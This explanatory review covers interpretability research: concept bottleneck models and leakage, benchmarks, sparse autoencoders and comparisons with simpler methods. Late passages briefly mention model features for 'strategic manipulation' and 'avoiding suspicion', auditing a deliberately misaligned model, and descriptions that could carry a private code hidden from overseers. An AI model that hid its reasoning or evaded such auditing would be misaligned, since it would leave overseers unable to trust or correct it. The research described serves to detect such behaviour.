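The 340 labelled images brought large gains in every task except birds, where VLG-CBM already scored nearly as well. The bird scores may overstate how well a model recognizes the concepts, because it can get the usual species-wide labels right by recognizing the species. In the skin data, the seven "concepts" are types of lesion, and the task is only to decide whether a lesion is malignant. This result shows that the labels help with specialist categories, but not that the model can explain a diagnosis through visible signs.

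The method's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. The mismatch was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models without human labels. This helps people decide which concepts to check.

Debole and colleagues compared methods of concept detection on four datasets with two image networks. In two of the eight comparisons, a simple linear classifier trained on a similar number of labelled images did at least as well as the Gaussian process. Much of the benefit seems to come from having some reliable labels and a good representation to apply them to, rather than from the Gaussian process itself.

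Kumar and colleagues paid at most four cents per label. At that price, labelling all 112 bird concepts in 340 photographs would take at most 38,080 labels and cost about $1,500. Labelling all 4,800 training photographs would take 537,600 labels and cost about $21,500.

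## Whether the learned concepts mean what their names say, 2021 to 2026

Human labels make concept predictions more accurate, but a prediction that matches its label can still carry other information. A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a probability, such as 0.83 for "red wings", and the exact number can depend on things unrelated to wings. This problem, called leakage, can make both explanations and corrections unreliable.

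### One concept that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage using the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained bottleneck models, each on only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a model given the radiologists' true label for that concept. The table gives the errors, measured in grades, with the range across the ten concepts.

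| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten, and far better than its true label did. The concept's value must therefore have contained other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues thought the other two kinds of training avoided this, because the concept predictor never learns from the grades. Even so, the concept values from the sequential models gave slightly lower errors than the true labels for nine of the ten concepts.

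In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that concept predictions leak extra information even under sequential training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always "no", so the true labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities correctly classified 69% of the digits as odd or even, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities depend on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, a 9 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network can use that difference.

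Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each a random division of the images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 according to a weighted sum of their pixels. One network learned to predict these concepts, and another used the predictions to tell odd digits from even ones. "Soft" values are the predicted probabilities, and "hard" values are the yes-or-no labels.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
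|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% directly from the pixels. Predictions from the soft values approach this figure as the number of concepts grows. Similarly, random words worked about as well as real descriptions in large CLIP vocabularies. The fact that a concept value helps predict a disease is therefore weak evidence that the named symptom is related to the disease.

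### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed scores for leakage about the answer and for leakage between concepts. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the score for leakage about the answer as

leakage = max(0, I(*c*, *y*)/H(*y*) − I(*c**, *y*)/H(*y*)).

Here *c* is the predicted concept, *c** is the true one and *y* is the class. H(*y*) is the entropy of the class, the measure of uncertainty that ID3 used to build decision trees. The mutual information I(*c*, *y*) is how much knowing *c* reduces that uncertainty.

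Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cardinals and tanagers, so H(*y*) is 1 bit. Half of the birds of each species face left, and a model predicts the concept "facing left":

| Bird | True concept | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal facing left | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tanager facing left | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cardinal facing right | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tanager facing right | 0 | 0.1 |

The true concept is unrelated to the species, so I(*c**, *y*) = 0. A model that passed on the true values would have a leakage score of 0. But each predicted probability occurs with only one species, so I(*c*, *y*) = 1 bit and the score is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because every probability is on the correct side of 0.5.

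The score considers one concept at a time, so it misses concepts that reveal the class only in combination, like the two digits in the exclusive-or task. It also depends on the labels. In the standard bird data, every photograph of a species has the same labels. If 40 of 200 equally common species have the label "red wings", the label carries 0.72 bits about the species. A yes-or-no prediction that is "yes" as often as the label can't carry more than that, so its score would be 0 even if the network recognized the species and looked up the label without using the wings.

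### Hard values, spare units and penalties

One remedy is to round every concept value to "yes" or "no" before predicting the answer, as Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. This removes the fine differences in the bird-direction example. But it also discards the model's uncertainty and prevents the model from using information the concepts leave out. The experiment with random concepts suggests that many yes-or-no values together can still carry unintended information.

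Another idea is that the spare, unlabelled units of a side channel might absorb the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on invented data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. They labelled only two of the concepts. Half the time these two agree and determine the answer. Otherwise the model has to guess, so the best possible accuracy from these two concepts alone is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%, so its two values must have contained information about the missing concept. When they added a spare unit, the labelled values still contained some of that information, and the spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept.

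Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each value to contain its concept but never forbids it to contain anything else. Their minimal bottleneck adds a penalty for the rest. It gives every yes-or-no concept a target of 3 when present and −3 when absent, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the value, and charges

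½(value − target)².

Suppose the network gives a cardinal's crest a value of 5 and another bird's crest a value of 2. The ordinary concept loss is lower for 5, because 5 corresponds to a higher probability. The penalty is 2 for the first bird and 0.5 for the second, and it reaches zero only when both values are 3. If every crested bird has the same value, the value can't show which crested bird it is. But when differences in the value help identify the species, keeping them lowers the loss for the answer, so the result depends on the weight of the penalty.

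### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Most real concept vocabularies are incomplete, and few people want a readable model that is often wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- The leaked information covers what the concepts leave out about the answer.
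- Information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept.

The second condition is hard to enforce directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalizes any error left in the answer after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. This loss favors models that use corrected concepts and reserve their other units for information the concepts lack.

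One test used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and gave the model 500 additional unlabelled units. Trained with the extra loss, this model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, which was trained independently and had no spare units. The two models detected the concepts about equally well. The model with spare units also responded to corrections, whereas a model of this kind trained without the extra loss barely did. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 belonged to the same concepts as in the strict bottleneck. The average was 4.5 between two strict bottlenecks with different random seeds, and only 2.0 between the strict bottleneck and a model with spare units but no extra loss.

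These results show that leakage does not always ruin interventions. They are less convincing as a defence of the explanations, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that without leakage the explanation would be no more complete and the model would be less accurate. But a person can trace a mistake in a strict bottleneck with hard values, because the answer follows from the listed concepts. When 500 unnamed units contribute, the mistake may have come from any of them. Barbiero and colleagues accept controlled leakage about the answer when concepts are incomplete, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable.

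### Does "red wings" come from the wings?

A concept value can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues highlighted the pixels that most affected the concept "wing pattern" and found that these pixels covered the entire bird. For "leg color", the highlighted pixels were not on the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. Their evidence is limited to example pictures, and they acknowledge that highlighting methods may not suit bottleneck models.

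*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later studies that measured the problem in other ways. Qihan Huang and colleagues (2024) checked whether a concept's strongest response fell near the correct body part, as marked in the bird dataset. Most concepts failed this test in all eight network designs. Naveen Raman and colleagues (2025) covered parts of the photographs and found that concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether the covered part was relevant or not. Sujin Jeon and colleagues (2025) deleted the relevant region and found that the concept values of label-free models kept 87% to 90% of their size.

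Inferring a bird's wing color from its other parts is sometimes reasonable. If a leaf hides a male cardinal's wing, the red head is good evidence that the wing is red. But the concept's value then means that the bird probably has red wings, and a birdwatcher who takes it to mean that red wings are visible will misread it.

### CBM-Bench

Most papers on bottleneck models still report only task and concept accuracy. In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues ran the other tests on one set of models. They used the bird data and two collections with labelled parts, PartImageNet (158 classes, 40 parts) and Pascal-Part (20 classes, 89 parts). Each cell below gives task accuracy, then concept accuracy.

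| Model | Values | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts predicted in sequence | hard | 72% / 96% | 9% / 98% | 58% / 97% |
| Stochastic, links vary by image | hard | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 70% / 96% |
| Stochastic, same links for all images | hard | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 52% / 96% |
| Standard bottleneck | soft | 70% / 95% | 71% / 99% | 80% / 96% |
| Concepts as vectors | soft | 73% / 96% | 75% / 98% | 81% / 96% |
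| Minimal bottleneck | soft | 74% / 72% | 72% / 98% | 83% / 77% |
| Ordinary network | none | 73% | 77% | 89% |

Leakage is clearest on PartImageNet. A classifier that receives the true parts can identify only about 12% of the images, because many classes have the same parts. The hard models come close to this limit. The soft models detect the parts about as well but identify 71% to 75% of the images, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than which parts are present. The minimal bottleneck is one of these soft models, so its penalty did not create a real bottleneck here, though a heavier penalty might have. Its concept accuracy on birds is 72%, which is lower than it would get by always answering "no".

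The leakage scores were consistent with this. They were close to zero for the hard models and higher for the soft ones, especially on the two collections with labelled parts. For birds, the hard models were almost certain to score near zero, because a yes-or-no value can hardly score above zero when the labels are species-wide.

All the models did badly on locality. One test uses artificial bird pictures in which a new attribute, such as a different wing color, replaces the original one. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the pictures and correctly marked the original as absent in 50% to 61%. This suggests they had memorized the combinations of attributes typical of each species.

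Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of each concept's highlighting fell inside the region people marked for it. On Pascal-Part, only 5% to 10% did, although many of the parts are tiny. On birds, 22% to 68% did, depending on the model and the highlighting method. Two of the three highlighting methods ranked the models on birds in practically unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.03. The test is therefore better evidence of a general weakness than of which model is best.

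### Concepts found without labels

Models that discover their own concepts have no true labels to compare them with, so Alshami and colleagues took the 15 images with the highest score for each concept and used another network to compare the highlighted regions. If the regions fall into separate visual clusters, the concept probably has more than one meaning. They also calculated the average cosine similarity between a concept's highlighted regions across images. The table gives results for 5,000 everyday photographs.

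| Model | Source of concepts | Concepts with several clusters | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | Nested sparse autoencoder | 33% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | Groups of image segments | 38% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | Nested sparse autoencoder | 39% | 0.349 |
| Discover-then-name | Sparse autoencoder | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP with visual prompts | 65% | 0.160 |

A nested autoencoder has to rebuild its input from small parts of its dictionary as well as from larger ones, which encourages it to learn concepts at several levels of detail. The results on the new measure favor this design, but CFM and MSAE had been among the worst on an older measure based on a language model's descriptions of the regions. Alshami and colleagues compared both measures with the judgments of 45 people on 60 concepts. The new measure correlated with those judgments at 0.51 and the old one at 0.18, so the new one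 is better but still far from a substitute for asking people. Some rankings also change with the cutoff for counting clusters as separate. Two of the people who built the benchmark also helped develop CFM, so an independent test would be useful.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues examined the bird dataset that much of the evidence for bottleneck models comes from. They found that the species-wide concept labels matched the original labels for each photograph only 82% of the time. A model that perfectly predicted the original labels would therefore be 82% accurate on the species-wide labels, but the usual models reach about 95%. They can do this by recognizing the species and predicting its typical attributes, including those that a photograph doesn't show.

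Some of the disagreement is human error, but restricting the comparison to labels the online workers were certain about raised agreement only to 84%.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the species from the original concept labels alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the usual bottleneck models. Concepts that mean what their names say might still support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label omits details such as the shade of red, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

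Some of the extra accuracy doesn't come from the concept values. The model that represents concepts as vectors identified 76.9% of the birds. A simple classifier identified 69.7% using only the model's displayed concept values and 75.0% using its vectors. The gap between the model's accuracy and the accuracy from its displayed values was therefore 7.2 percentage points, and it grew to 15 when the model was trained on labels for individual photographs. For a standard bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 points with species-wide labels and one point with labels for individual photographs.

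The rest of the extra accuracy comes from the concept values. To find out why, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph could affect each value, then trained a simple classifier to identify the species from the values.

| Largest area behind a concept value | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
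| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about the species seems to come from outside the small patch that shows the concept. But the smaller patches also lowered concept accuracy, and the change of network may have had other effects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wider view. Training the 33-pixel model on the species as well raised its species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered its concept accuracy to 70.6%.

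A model that relies on a small patch of an image can still rely on the wrong patch. With species-wide labels, the 33-pixel model's strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of the head concepts it detected, but only 18% of the body concepts. It often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. Training on individual photographs raised the figure to 46% for body concepts but lowered it to 59% for head concepts. The figures for tail and leg concepts remained below 10%.

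Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept describes. In the model with concept vectors, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, about 0.017 more than blurring a random area, but it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone looking at the concept values could not tell why the answer had changed. The researchers did not test interventions directly, but a person who corrects "red wings" after checking the wing may be changing a number that the model based on the head.

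### Do the concepts help people?

In the usual tests of interventions, a program replaces wrong concept values with stored labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how 705 people used the models. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 participants distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Both models had six concepts, because earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that people find large numbers of concepts impractical. The three CBM-Bench models that use sparse autoencoders activated between 95 and 615 concepts for an average bird photograph.

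Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

| Support | Emails correct | Birds correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, and none was significantly better than the others overall. But when the model was wrong, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. For birds, people did significantly better with concepts than with no support. The difference between seeing concepts they could change and seeing only the answer was not significant.

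Bogani and colleagues found a significant advantage over the answer alone for birds, 86% compared with 79%, after excluding the 30 of 86 people who never changed a concept. The exclusion weakens the comparison because people who changed concepts may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the full explanation. But motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task. The conditions also favored the bird model, because the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand.

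Participants changed wrong concept values more often than correct ones, but they left most errors in place. With birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Tests in which a program corrects every selected concept therefore probably overestimate how much human corrections help in practice.

When asked whether the model could outperform a novice, people in both studies who had changed concepts rated it slightly lower than those who saw only its answer. Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may have reduced trust. The lower ratings could be sensible, since these participants had more chances to notice the model's mistakes.

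## Concepts in large language models, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can list every concept that a large language model needs to represent, because the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text on any subject. Researchers therefore mostly looked for concepts in models that were already trained, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. Single units were again hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

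### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

A common explanation for such mixed units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call it one hypothesized cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, where the features' directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

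A triangle is enough to show how this works. Suppose two units have to represent three features:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal citation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text contains only a DNA sequence, its scores along the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero leaves only DNA. If the text contains both Arabic script and DNA, the units add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are still detectable, though their scores are lower. If all three features occur together, the units add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together, and most subjects are absent from most texts.

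Training can produce units that respond to unrelated things even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they first tried to train models without it. They explain it with an example in which a model has a single unit that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token. If the unit turns on for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the unit turns on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2 = 0.69, so training favors this unit even though it is harder to interpret.

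### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites its representations using a larger dictionary of directions. Researchers call the dictionary items features and hope that each will match one concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the two parts. The encoder calculates how active each feature *i* is for a representation *x*:

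*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

The decoder then adds up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, plus a fixed list of numbers *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these except *x* to reduce the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

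Take the three directions from the triangle, each of length 1, as the dictionary, and let *c* be zero. Suppose a text has the representation (2, 0.1) and *λ* is 0.1. If the encoder uses the same directions with a *b* of −0.1, the activity of "Arabic script" is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the other two features are at zero. A perfect reconstruction is possible, but it needs a little of the DNA feature as well:

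| Features used | Rebuilt representation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × Arabic | (1.9, 0) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 2.06 × Arabic + 0.12 × DNA | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The first option has the lower loss, so training favors the simpler description despite its small error. This preference depends on *λ*, which the researchers choose. People or another language model must then name the features.

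### From 512 units to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of the transformer design that modern language models use. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion representations from 512 of its units and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single unit responded specifically to Arabic script, and the unit that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When the researchers held the feature at its highest observed value, the model began to produce Arabic script after a prompt that counted from one to ten.

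They chose that feature partly because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. In a broader test, one author scored a sample of 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. A score above 8 meant that the pattern was quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the author couldn't guess what it represented. A larger automated test found a smaller difference. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature or unit, then used it to judge which tokens the feature or unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, compared with 50% for random guessing.

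Rebuilding the layer's output from the 4,096 features preserved only 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%, but that was too many for anyone to inspect by hand.

Templeton and colleagues then studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the representations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so around 12 million were active at least once.

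One of these features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to mistakes in three programming languages but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. The researchers checked a few such features by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages from 0 to 3 on how well they matched each feature's description. Passages that strongly activated a feature matched its description well, while those that activated it more weakly were often only loosely related to it.

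That test shows whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which matters more for detecting dangerous behavior.

They also changed the features' values while the model was running:

| Feature | New value, relative to its highest normal value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model described itself as the bridge |
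| Errors in code | 3 times, with correct code | It produced an error message |
| Errors in code | −5 times, with faulty code | It gave the output that corrected code would have produced |
| Addition | 5 times, with code that multiplies 1 by 2 | It answered 3 and explained that the code adds |

These results are much better evidence than a list of matching passages, because the names came from the passages alone and still predicted the effects. But the feature values were far outside the normal range, so the results show more about what a feature can make the model do than about how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

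### Different seeds, different features

If the features were the model's own basic concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same data should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity between partners. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

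In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features from one layer were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters (adjustable weights). Paulo and Belrose also trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some were clear. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature. Anyone who used only the second autoencoder would not know that this feature was missing. This is a consequence of weak identifiability, since many dictionaries describe the same representations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a representation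 rather than a complete list of what a model uses.

Features overlapped more in autoencoders with the penalty described above than in the newer TopK kind, which keep a fixed number of features active. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can function similarly without learning the same features.

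*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, autoencoders explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including tests of interpretability. A good score may therefore show that the test is too easy, as with the random words in CLIP vocabularies.

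### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways to detect and control concepts. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers across the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. The concepts came from the automatically generated names of existing autoencoder features. For each one, a language model helped produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

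The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

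| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average representations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

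The third method is very simple. It averages the representations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as a concept direction. It beat the autoencoders at both tasks.

Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of their poor detection came from poor names rather than missing features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names often describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. But counting words scored 0.914, which suggests that vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept in the artificial texts. Better feature selection did not help with steering. The linear classifier was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reliably detects a concept may be of little use for controlling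 it.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named the features using human labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag. After discarding rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting was still better, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the model had been trained to follow instructions.

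Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could handle them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their autoencoders represented best. Jørgensen and Hansen's results therefore show that some features work well, but not that a user's chosen concept will have a feature that does. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labor, using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones.

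### What laboratories use

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler classifiers outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. But it later released a second large collection of autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2.

In February 2026, Anthropic used autoencoder features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It combined them with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's answer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's representations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features can help an investigator find suspicious behavior even if the dictionary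 of features is incomplete, but the absence of a feature does not prove that a model is safe.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic proposed replacing the dictionary with ordinary language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two language models together. One turns a representation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from the description. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

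A description can express a thought that no single dictionary item covers, and people can read it directly. But accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is true. The two models could come to use word choice as a private code, another form of leakage. The researchers therefore have to test the descriptions against other evidence about the model.

### Building the concepts in

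Some researchers train language models with named concepts from the start. Early models of this kind only classified text and relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in each example. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of GPT-4 labels by scoring concepts automatically, which let them train on datasets of more than 500,000 examples. Their classifiers work like the label-free image models and were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers.

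Generating text is harder, because a short list of concepts cannot determine the next word. A concept such as "positive review" leaves nearly every word open. Sun and colleagues therefore gave an eight-billion-parameter model a side channel, like those in some image models, to carry most of the content. During training, they penalized the side channel for containing information about the named concepts, so that users could still control the output by changing a concept's value.

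Later models used far more concepts. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with up to three billion parameters on protein sequences, using more than 700 known biological properties as concepts. They reported performance comparable to ordinary protein models. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text model that splits its representation into about 33,000 labeled concepts, about 100,000 concepts discovered during training, and a remainder. Guide Labs reports that the two sets of concepts together supply more than 84% of the contribution to each predicted token.

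Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and Guide Labs reports that it performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests the concepts reduce performance only modestly, if at all, but the models also differ in design and data, so the comparison can't isolate the concepts' effect. A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether they use the concepts. The 84% also includes the discovered concepts, which somebody still has to name, and a high share doesn't show that each label matches what its concept responds to.

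### New words for machine concepts

All these methods describe models using existing words. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that this will often fail because models and people categorize the world differently. They proposed inventing words for human concepts that models should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. People already coin words, such as "doomscrolling", when a new idea becomes useful.

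To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Their first examples were a word that made answers longer and one that made them more varied. In a follow-up later that year, they asked models to define such words and tested each definition by using it in place of the word. Some definitions had the right effect on the model but seemed to people to be unrelated to the word's meaning, so a definition can pass this test and still mislead a human reader.

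Length and variety are familiar ideas, so these experiments don't show whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in work first released in 2023, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and looked for directions in its representation that separated the two.

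They then kept only the directions whose concepts were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It was new if representations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than those from human games did.

Four top grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last round than in the first. This comes close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to perform better after a program teaches them. However, the study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier positions may explain some of the improvement. The players also learned from positions and moves rather than a stated rule, and each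 may have formed a different idea of what the examples had in common.
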